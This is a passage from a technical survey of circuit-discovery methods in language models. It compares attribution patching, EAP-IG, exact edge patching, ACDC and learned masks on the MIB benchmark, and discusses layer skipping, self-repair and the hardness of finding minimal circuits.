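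The two gradient methods differed most on subject–verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are") and on naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"). On agreement, plain attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits until they had 1,000 edges. It gave a low score to an essential edge, the one from the token vectors to the first MLP. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges in the circuit, and removing these dead ends left its circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. On categories, the EAP-IG circuit found with KL divergence was fully faithful at 2,000 edges, while the plain one was about halfway to full faithfulness. KL divergence is usable with EAP-IG because its gradient is zero only at the clean prompt, and most of the blended prompts differ from that prompt.

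Integrated gradients did not help on the Mary and John task. Both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the logit difference, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

The results also weaken Syed and colleagues' earlier evidence for attribution patching, which was that its circuits agreed with human-made ones. A circuit can include nearly all the right components and still fail because it lacks a few connections. The smallest attribution-patching circuit that contained 90% of the known components for the Mary and John task had a faithfulness of zero. For the task of naming a later year, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

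More accurate scores do not fully explain why EAP-IG circuits are more faithful. EAP-IG's average error was not consistently lower than that of plain attribution patching, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact patching. It agreed better, however, on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

This may also be why few steps are enough. Circuits made with two steps were unfaithful on the later-year task, but those made with 3 to 50 steps were all about equally good. Hanna and colleagues chose five to be safe. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the true integral. A clean prompt and its corrupted version are probably closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline, so the gradient can vary less between them.

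Implementations differ in where they place the steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that MIB's code, when run with a single step, computes the gradient at the corrupted prompt, not the clean one. Comparing one step with five in that code therefore changes the starting point as well as the number of steps.

### How MIB scores a circuit method

In MIB's circuit track, Mueller and colleagues compare methods on larger models. The track covers four tasks (Mary and John, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the ARC science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It leaves out combinations of task and model where the model performs poorly.

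Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits that keep the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of them. It replaces all other edges with their values on the corrupted prompt and computes the faithfulness f of each circuit. Two scores then summarise the curve of f against circuit size k:

- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk. Higher is better. It favours edges that help the model give the right answer.
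- CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk. Zero is best. It favours circuits that match the full model, including the parts that work against the right answer.

Because k runs from 0 to 1 on a linear scale, large circuits dominate both scores. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 5% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 10% on would have a CMD of about 0.07. That is close to the best scores on some tasks, even though the method would fail at the sizes Hanna and colleagues were looking for, 1 to 2% of the edges. A random ranking has a CMD of about 0.75, which would result if faithfulness stayed near 0 until half the edges were included and then rose steadily to 1.

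The table shows CMD on the public test set, with a dash where exact patching would have taken too long.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mary and John | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2 2B, Mary and John | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
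| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – |

The activation version, which needs a separate set of runs at every layer, is at most a small improvement on the input version. Over all eleven combinations of model and task, the input version averages 0.07 and the activation version 0.09, where lower is better. The two ARC sets on Llama account for all of that difference. Over the other nine combinations, the activation version is slightly better, averaging 0.041 against 0.047.

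The multiple-choice result on Qwen (0.05 against 0.08) comes from only 50 test prompts, but it was the same on a second, private set of 50. The reverse result on ARC-Easy is more reliable because each test set has 1,188 questions, and the private one gave 0.30 against 0.10. Small circuits also cannot be the main cause of a gap that large unless their faithfulness is far outside the usual range, because sizes up to 5% make up only a twentieth of the scale. Nobody has explained why the activation version does so badly on ARC-Easy. The model is the deepest of the four, but it gives near-perfect scores on arithmetic and on Mary and John.

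The input version's advantage is clearer on CPR. On Mary and John, it scored 3.20 with Gemma-2, against 2.07 for the activation version, and 2.08 against 1.60 with Llama. The activation version scored higher on ARC-Easy with Gemma-2, at 1.70 against 1.53.

MIB also includes a small six-layer transformer that its developers trained to solve the Mary and John task through a known circuit. Because the circuit is known, they could check directly whether a method ranks true edges above false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The activation version scored highest, at 0.81. The input version scored 0.71, slightly below attribution patching without integration (0.73). The slower activation version can therefore be better at finding the true edges without doing better on the benchmark's main tasks.

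### Why exact edge patching did not always win

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but much worse than its approximations on Qwen, even though it should set the upper limit for them. On the model with the known circuit, it scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor results are partly due to the method's long running time, which forced them to use fewer examples.

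The deeper problem is that exact patching corrupts one edge while everything else stays clean, whereas the benchmark corrupts most of the network at once.

For example, when either of two components is enough for the answer, exact patching scores each one zero, so a circuit built from its scores leaves out both and fails. The output in such a case could be M = A + B − AB, where A and B represent the two components and run from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). The input version of EAP-IG moves A and B together. When both equal α, the slope with respect to A is 1 − α, which averages one half over the path. Each component therefore gets a score of one half, and the two scores add up to the full loss from removing both.

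In this example, an approximation that is wrong about single patches is more useful for choosing a circuit. The activation version lacks this advantage because it changes A while B stays clean, so it finds a slope of zero, as exact patching does. The activation version still scored 0.01 on Qwen, so redundancy between layers cannot explain all of the 0.49 for exact patching there. The smaller sample may well account for much of it.

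Considering many edges together does not guarantee the best result either. UGS, which learns a mask over all the edges at once, was competitive but did not come first. It also needed too much memory for the larger models, even on an 80 GB GPU.

### Later entries on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported the results of an open competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and most of these methods reused EAP-IG scores.

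One team averaged the edge scores from attribution patching and both versions of EAP-IG. Adding a learned mask, initialized from EAP-IG scores, to the average gave the highest CPR on GPT-2 small, 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the input version of EAP-IG alone and 2.30 for exact patching. Any average that includes the activation version also requires that version's computation, which grows with depth. The team entered results only for the two smallest models.

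Another team kept the scores but changed how it selected edges. Because an edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others, the team recomputed the averages on many resampled sets of prompts and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. On Mary and John, this method matched or slightly improved on the best CMD for several models. But on multiple choice with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, about three times worse than EAP-IG's.

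A third method scored whole paths from input to output. It did well on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, and poorly on Qwen, with 0.57. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare running times, so we cannot tell from the competition whether any gain justified the computation it required.

RelP, the relevance-based method from the last section, avoids the repeated steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* takes the MIB developers' code for integrated gradients and replaces the repeated steps with RelP's single backward pass. On the Llama tasks, the paper finds that RelP works well for edges between whole components as well as for neurons.

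By September 2026, a learned ranking had taken first place on the leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains one score per edge so that the top-ranked edges preserve the answer at every circuit size. It is closely related to integrated gradients, since after one step of ordinary gradient descent the learned scores are, on average, a version of integrated gradients up to a constant shift.

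An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference, averaged over all sizes, is more than five times the model's, so the score doesn't show that the circuits behave like the model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others, and that the metric gives little weight to small circuits. They propose another measure, the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale. Their method also does well on that measure, which is better evidence than the leaderboard score.

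### Weighting each step by how far the activation moves

The input version of EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. This gives every step the same weight, even if the activation barely moves during some of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace this with conductance, which pairs each gradient with the movement that takes place at that step. If the path has K steps and aᵏ is the activation after k of them, the two scores are:

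EAP-IG: (aᴷ − a⁰) · (1/K) Σ ∇M(xᵏ)

CEAP: Σ ∇M(xᵏ) · (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ)

Here xᵏ is the blended input, ∇M(xᵏ) is the gradient with respect to the activation at that input, and k runs from 0 to K − 1.

Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises steadily to 1 in the second half. The output rises with slope 10 until the activation reaches 0.1 and is flat after that, so the activation's true effect is 1. The slope is 10 for the first 55% of the path, so with many steps EAP-IG finds an average gradient of 5.5. It multiplies this by the activation's total change of 1, which gives a score of 5.5. CEAP counts the slope of 10 only while the activation moves from 0 to 0.1, so its score is 10 × 0.1 = 1.

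A second activation that covers the same range with a constant slope of 2 has a true effect of 2, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG would therefore rank the weaker activation above the stronger one. Wu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with conductance when the output is a sum of separate branches. A transformer's residual stream is also a sum of branches, but they feed into one another, so the proof does not cover a whole network.

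CEAP needs the same number of passes as EAP-IG, because the blended runs already compute the activations at every step. The number of passes therefore does not grow with depth either.

To test it, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found a circuit from each set. They measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. On two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another as much as EAP-IG's or more. Faithfulness was similar, so the improvement is in stability, with little gain in faithfulness.

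### Circuits that change with the wording

A better formula did not remove a larger source of variation, the sentence template. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, and the circuits depended heavily on the template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A circuit averaged over many templates may therefore be a mixture that the model never uses as a whole. Wu and colleagues argue that developers cannot reliably predict how steering such a circuit will affect the model's behavior on wordings they have not tried. They also tested models trained to have sparse weights, which other researchers had hoped would give one compact circuit per task, and found no strong evidence that sparsity solved the problem.

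Some of the apparent variation between prompts comes from the metric. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes erratic when the full model hardly responds to the change of prompt. If the model's response is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.72, the circuit is off by 10%. If the responses are 0.02 and 0.10, the difference is still 0.08, but the circuit is off by 400%. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores tended to occur on prompts where the full model hardly responded, and they consider this kind of variance largely harmless.

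The choice of gradient method can affect which components are in a circuit more than the choice of task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) covers six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 when the units were attention heads and MLPs. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

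The EAP-IG circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt. At one typical setting, components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up 89% of a single prompt's circuit. But the circuits were not specific to the task, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Li and Subramani attribute this to MLP blocks that appear in nearly every circuit. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLPs made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits.

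With single MLP neurons as units, the circuits became specific to the task but inconsistent across prompts, with shared neurons making up only about 4% of each prompt's circuit. A high faithfulness score would not reveal a lack of specificity or consistency, because it measures only whether a circuit is enough to perform the task.

### Combining scores within one layer

The methods described so far score an edge by its effect on the model's final output. Another approach scores each step of the computation separately and multiplies the scores along a path. If that worked, researchers could analyse layers in parallel and combine the results afterwards. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tests the smallest case, the two steps inside a single layer.

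Their method, layer-wise integrated gradients, gives three sets of shares for each output token:

1. Attention shares measure how much each input token contributes to each head's output.
2. MLP shares measure how much each head contributes to the layer's output.
3. Whole-layer shares measure directly how much each input token contributes to the layer's output.

Integrated gradients attributes a single number to its inputs, so LIG uses the output vector's distance from its baseline value. The shares in each set add to 1. Multiplying a token's attention share by the head's MLP share and summing over heads gives the token's predicted share for the whole layer. For example, if a token provides 80% of one head's output and 20% of another's, and each head has an MLP share of 50%, the token's predicted share is 50%.

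Suzuki and colleagues compared predicted and direct shares on 1,700 English sentences in BERT-base, a 12-layer model. In the best configuration, the average distance between them was 0.214. With only two tokens, a 60/40 split and a 45/55 split would be about that far apart. The parts therefore reproduce the whole only roughly, even within one layer.

The result also depends on the baseline, the starting point from which integrated gradients measures change. The figure of 0.214 comes from a baseline that replaces every input token with the token under study. With a baseline of zero for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, because the baseline changes what the shares measure. With the zero baseline, the whole-layer calculation also varies the token's own residual stream, which the MLP calculation holds fixed. Changing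 the baseline for the MLP step alone made almost no difference.

Suzuki and colleagues did not multiply shares across layers. If each layer adds its own error, a product over all 12 layers could be much less accurate than 0.214 suggests. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate integration for each head and each step inside the layer, with about 32 points along each path. They give this as their reason for testing only BERT-base.

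### What IG-Lens gains by skipping the later layers

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) measures how much each layer adds to the probability of a chosen token. It avoids the depth bottleneck by skipping the layers above the one under study and using the logit lens to read the probability, p(h), directly from the residual stream h after that layer.

IG-Lens then follows a path from a baseline vector to the stream after the first chosen layer, from there to the next chosen layer, and so on to the last. It gives each layer the integral of the gradient along the segment that ends there. By the same calculus that makes integrated gradients exact, this integral equals the difference between the two ends:

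credit(l) = p(h_l) − p(h_{l−1}).

The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, so the credits add up exactly to the total change in probability. The formula also requires no integration, gradients or intermediate steps, so the method reduces to subtracting successive logit-lens readings.

One forward pass supplies the stream at every layer, and the readings can then share a batch because none of them involves attention between tokens. Most of the extra memory goes to the vocabulary scores, which take about 0.8 gigabytes for 100 tokens, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 at two bytes per score. The program can process them in smaller portions to reduce memory use.

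When Llama-3.2-1B answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, the last token of "Hanoi" gets 0.59 of its probability from the final layer. The word "capital" has gained 0.96 by layer 12, loses 0.08 at layer 14 and regains it at layer 15. These amounts depend on which layers the researcher includes, because each included layer is also credited with the contribution of any layers skipped just before it.

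IG-Lens leaves out every effect that passes through a later layer. In the two-layer network, the successive values of the stream are 1, 3 and 4. Reading them off in the same way credits the first layer with 2 and the second with 1. But removing the first layer's output lowers the final value by 3, because the second layer's contribution exists only because of the first.

In a language model, the omission can hide a necessary component entirely. The early heads that detect the second "John" write a signal for later heads, not the name "Mary". A reading taken just after these early heads may therefore show little change in the probability of "Mary", even though the model needs their signal to find the answer.

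Nguyen acknowledges this limit and recommends other tools for measuring a layer's total effect. He proposes checking the credits by ablating or patching the layer where most of a token's probability appears, then comparing the damage with the damage from doing the same at other layers. The paper describes this test but does not run it.

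## Ablation experiments and effects that do not add up

The most drastic form of ablation removes a whole layer. Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so the next layer can still run when that output is missing. This lets researchers skip, reorder or repeat a trained model's layers without changing any weights, and the resulting drop in performance shows how much the layers depend on one another.

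### Skipping, reordering and parallel layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the layers of several models, mainly the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. The first few layers and the last one or two were essential. In the middle, performance declined gradually as the changes affected more layers. The damage increased from shuffling the middle layers, to reversing them, to running them all in parallel on the same input, to skipping them. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer was by far the worst and soon reduced the model to guessing. The middle layers therefore seem to use a common format for their inputs and outputs, but they don't all perform the same computation.

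Tolerance also depends on the task. Scores on maths and abstract reasoning fell fastest under most of the changes. When the middle layers ran in parallel, GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, was the only benchmark where scores did not decline gradually. Sun and colleagues recovered part of the loss by feeding the averaged output of the parallel layers back into them for several rounds. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. This resembles Jacobi iteration, in which each round carries information one layer further.

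*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* gives figures for the same model.

| Change to Llama 2 7B | Layers in sequence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 6.2 |
| Shuffle layers 15 to 25 | 32 | 9.1 |
| Run layers 17 to 27 in parallel | 23 | 9.3 |
| Run layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 19 | 9.1 |

At a perplexity of 6.2, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/6.2, or 16%. At 9.1, the probability is 11%. The paper calls this a minor degradation, and it is small for a network that has lost 13 of its 32 sequential steps, but it is a large change for anyone who wants to study the original model. Removing layers or averaging their weights did more harm than running them in parallel, and running them in parallel groups of three worked less well than running them in pairs.

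Two layers in sequence compute x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)). Running them in parallel replaces this with

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x),

which drops the effect of the first layer on the second. In the two-layer network, the parallel version gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 instead of 4, because the second layer receives 1 and stays below its threshold. Independent fitting makes a similar approximation when it ignores the changes at earlier layers.

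### Which layers depend on which

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these dependencies in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer s and recorded how much the output of each later layer l changed, relative to its normal size:

D(s, l) = ‖Δ_l − Δ̄_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖.

Here Δ_l is what layer l normally adds to the stream and Δ̄_l is what it adds after the skip. In the two-layer network, skipping the first layer changes the second layer's output from 1 to 0, so D is 1.

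Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama disturbed many later layers. Skipping one in the second half disturbed them much less but affected the prediction of the current token about as much. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the later tokens barely changed, except when they skipped some layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction, with each layer making a fairly independent adjustment. They used only ten GSM8K problems, but they report the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so averaging cannot explain the low values.

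If this pattern holds more widely, separately fitted changes should combine better in late layers than in early ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* does not test this prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same early-late difference in protein models, which process amino acids instead of words. Skipping early layers of the ESM2 models changed later layers more than skipping late ones did, though the pattern was less clear in ESM3.

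A skipped layer disturbs every layer after it, so D mixes direct dependence with effects that arrive through the layers in between. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also used a more selective test that Csordás and colleagues had introduced. The test takes the stored input to a later layer, subtracts what one earlier layer contributed, and recomputes only that later layer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so testing them all takes 496 layer computations, or 15.5 passes. Because the test leaves out every indirect effect, these computations can all run at once after the clean run, in the time of a single layer.

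In Qwen3-8B, later layers depended most on what the middle layers had written, and four other models showed the same broad pattern. This is compatible with the tolerance that Sun and colleagues found in the middle of the network, because that tolerance was weakest on maths problems, which Zhang and colleagues used. The same layer may be necessary for calculation but not for recalling facts, and results on other tasks fit this reading. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that decides for each input which layers to skip. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ran only about 30% of its 28 layers, and the method skipped layers 10 to 13 most often.

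### Self-repair

Ablating an important component often does less damage than its contribution suggests, because later parts of the network compensate for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed it in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual sentences. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token, while other later attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the predicted token, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain this redundancy.

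Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair precisely. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit if no later component responds. Then

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

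"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the components after the ablated head compensated for part of its lost effect, but not all of it. The amount of this self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the lost effect, so that the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct ablation scores by adding a fixed percentage.

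Some of the repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. Before the model computes its logits, a final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

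Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The type of ablation also matters. Zeroing one last-layer head of Pythia-160M could raise the correct logit when the head had been supporting it.

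Another part of the self-repair comes from heads that oppose the ablated ones. In GPT-2 small, three heads known as name movers copy "Mary" to the output, and two heads in layers 10 and 11 lower the predicted name's score. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads lower the score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this case to them.

The remainder comes from other components whose contributions change. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) measured the parts separately in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads ablated, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from MLPs and from heads that were neither ablated nor suppressing. Repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when the researchers stored some heads' weights in only four bits each, so it isn't specific to ablation.

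### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that the compensating parts are active all along, rather than waiting until another component fails, as the word "backup" suggests. In this account, a counterweight opposes a signal in the intact model, and ablating the signal's source releases that opposition.

To test this, they changed the signal gradually. They found one or two neurons that carry most of a model's judgement of whether a statement is true, and set the strength λ of that signal to values between 1 (normal) and −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

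E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose a neuron contributes 0.1 − 0.5λ to the correct answer, where λ is the strength of a signal, from 1 in the intact model to 0 when the signal is gone. Removing the signal raises the neuron's contribution from −0.4 to 0.1. An ablation experiment would count this increase of 0.5 as repair, although the neuron's contribution follows the same linear function of λ throughout. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat as λ fell and then rise.

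Across four models, 68 of the 81 components tested had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at two other strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

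This is good evidence that much self-repair is a standing feature of the network. It doesn't rule out dormant backups, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights pointed towards words for true and false, and the response was linear only within the signal's normal range. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggested. The two figures come from different tasks and components, so the share probably varies.

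### Components that look unimportant one at a time

Suppose a head in layer 9 adds 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A backup head in layer 10 adds whatever is needed to bring the total up to 3, and another in layer 11 does the same.

| Ablated components | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Any one of the three | 3 |
| Any two of the three | 3 |
| All three | 0 |

Each of the three components gets a score of zero when a researcher ablates it alone, and ablating any two also has no effect. Ablating all three removes the entire behaviour, and only that experiment shows that they are responsible for it. Someone who tried to suppress the behaviour by ablating the layer 9 head alone would also fail.

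Backups in real networks compensate less exactly, but the effect can be large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that compensate for the loss of the name movers. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

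Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. When they do, no score computed from those three quantities can distinguish them. This limit comes from measuring one component at a time, so better approximations, such as integrated gradients at each site, do not remove it.

Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With 141 candidates and two reference runs, this takes 284 passes, which can share batches because they don't depend on one another. A real backup ranked above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure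 fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

The researcher still has to know which components to remove first. In a deep model with no documented circuit, the researcher has to search for the main components, remove them and search again. Each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

### ACDC

ACDC, the greedy search that Syed and colleagues compared with attribution patching, measures each removal in the circuit that earlier removals have left. It tests the network's edges one at a time:

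1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. Start with the full network and choose an edge into the final output.
3. Replace what that edge carries with its corrupted value, run the model and compute the metric.
4. If the metric has barely changed, leave the edge corrupted. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go to the next edge, working back from the output to the input.

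Seth and colleagues describe ACDC as removing an edge if the metric stays within a set tolerance of its value for the full model. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10, and removing edge A worsens the metric by 0.09 while removing edge B worsens it by 0.02. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A and keeps B, because removing both would worsen the metric by 0.11. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A. The same tolerance can therefore produce different circuits, depending on the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

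Backups make the order matter even more. In the three-head example, a search that starts at the output removes the backup in layer 11, then the one in layer 10, and then has to keep the head in layer 9. A search in the other direction would keep only the backup in layer 11. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but neither shows that the network has two other ways to produce it.

The search needs a separate forward pass for each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, except those it can rule out, such as edges into a component that no longer reaches the output. Each test depends on the earlier decisions, so the passes have to run in sequence. Because the search goes backwards through the layers, it can reuse some activations. When it reaches an edge into layer 5, it has not yet changed anything before layer 5, so the activations from those earlier layers are still valid and only layers 5 to 11 have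 to run.

If we count only the layers that must run, ACDC needs at most 141,388 layer computations, equivalent to about 11,800 full passes. A model with 24 layers of the same size would need about 1.1 million layer computations. The work grows with roughly the cube of the depth, as it does for exact edge patching, but ACDC cannot batch its tests, so its running time grows just as fast.

### Learned masks

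A learned mask avoids the separate decisions. It gives every edge from a component u to a later component v a number m between 0 and 1, and replaces v's input with a blend of clean and corrupted outputs:

input to v = Σ [m·z_u + (1 − m)·z′_u].

Edge pruning assigns each edge a value and trains all the values together. One part of the training objective penalises any change in the model's output, and the other penalises the number of edges kept. After training, the edges with values near 1 form the circuit. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), from the MIB benchmark's circuit track, learns a probability of keeping each edge and estimates gradients by running the network with some edges partly ablated.

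The number of passes no longer depends on the number of edges, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every mask value. The updates still have to run in sequence, and each goes through all the layers. If training takes 1,000 updates on one batch, that makes about 2,000 sequential passes, half of them backward. IBCircuit, a related method in the library that Seth and colleagues built, trains for 1,000 epochs (full runs through the data) by default. It needs no corrupted prompts, so it also works where a matching pair is hard to write.

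Training masks on edges takes a lot of memory. In an ordinary pass through GPT-2 small, all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so the network needs only 25 inputs per token. With a mask on every edge, each head's query, key and value receives its own blend of earlier components' outputs, as does each MLP. That makes 445 inputs per token, and training has to store or recompute them for the backward pass.

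Training all the mask values jointly can account for interactions that single ablations miss. In the three-head example, the output gets worse only when all three mask values are low, so training can produce a mask that keeps one head. But the penalty for extra edges favours dropping the other two, so joint training finds only one of the circuits that would work, and which one may depend on the random starting values.

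### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Checking every possible circuit is infeasible, since the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of circuit search are computationally intractable even for plain MLPs, and that several kinds of approximation are hard too. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve all cases of these problems in time polynomial in the size of the network. The proofs concern the worst case, so the circuits in a particular trained model could still be easier to find.

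Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what weaker searches can guarantee. They distinguish four meanings of "minimal":

- Quasi-minimal: removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it.
- Cardinally minimal: no working circuit has fewer components.

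Their example of the gap between local and subset-minimal circuits uses XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing both copies leaves the circuit working, but removing either one alone breaks it. A search that tests one component at a time would therefore keep both.

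Stronger guarantees that a circuit is minimal take more tests. Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit by removing components in a fixed order and locating a point where the circuit goes from working to failing. For GPT-2 small's edges, this takes about 15 tests, while a single greedy sweep takes 32,491. Repeating the sweep until no single edge can be removed without breaking the circuit could take about a billion tests, and guarantees only local minimality.

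Hadad and colleagues prove that one greedy sweep finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. Ordinary faithfulness tests don't have this property, since an added component can bring in an effect that a removed component used to cancel. They get the property by using a stricter test. The circuit must match the full network on every input in a continuous range, for every combination of values the removed components could take on inputs from a range at least as wide. Neural network verification software can prove that a circuit passes.

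These proofs take a long time even for small networks. For an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, finding a circuit that provably works across a range of inputs took 2,971 seconds on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for a search that tested sample inputs. The proven circuits had 19 filters, compared with 16 for those found by sampling. Of the circuits found by sampling, 46.5% worked across the whole range, and on three other datasets the share was between 9.5% and 27.6%. The experiments cover four small vision tasks and no language models.

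To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. A working circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. The tests for blocking sets of a given size can run in parallel, so this step is less sequential than greedy search, but the number of candidate sets grows quickly with set size. They stopped at sets of three components, which gave a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit and sometimes the circuit itself.

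### What single-site patching can establish

Researchers often measure a head's effect in an otherwise intact model, then use the result to predict what happens when another head has also changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) examines when the data support such predictions.

Consider a site A that feeds a later site B, each summarised by one number, a and b. Suppose both are 0 on the clean prompt, and patching A to any value makes B recompute to the same value. Two possible rules for the output are

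y = b and y = b + a(b − a).

Patching A gives b = a and patching B leaves a = 0. The extra term is zero in both cases, so the two rules agree on every single-site experiment. Setting a = 1 and b = 3 together gives 3 under the first rule and 5 under the second.

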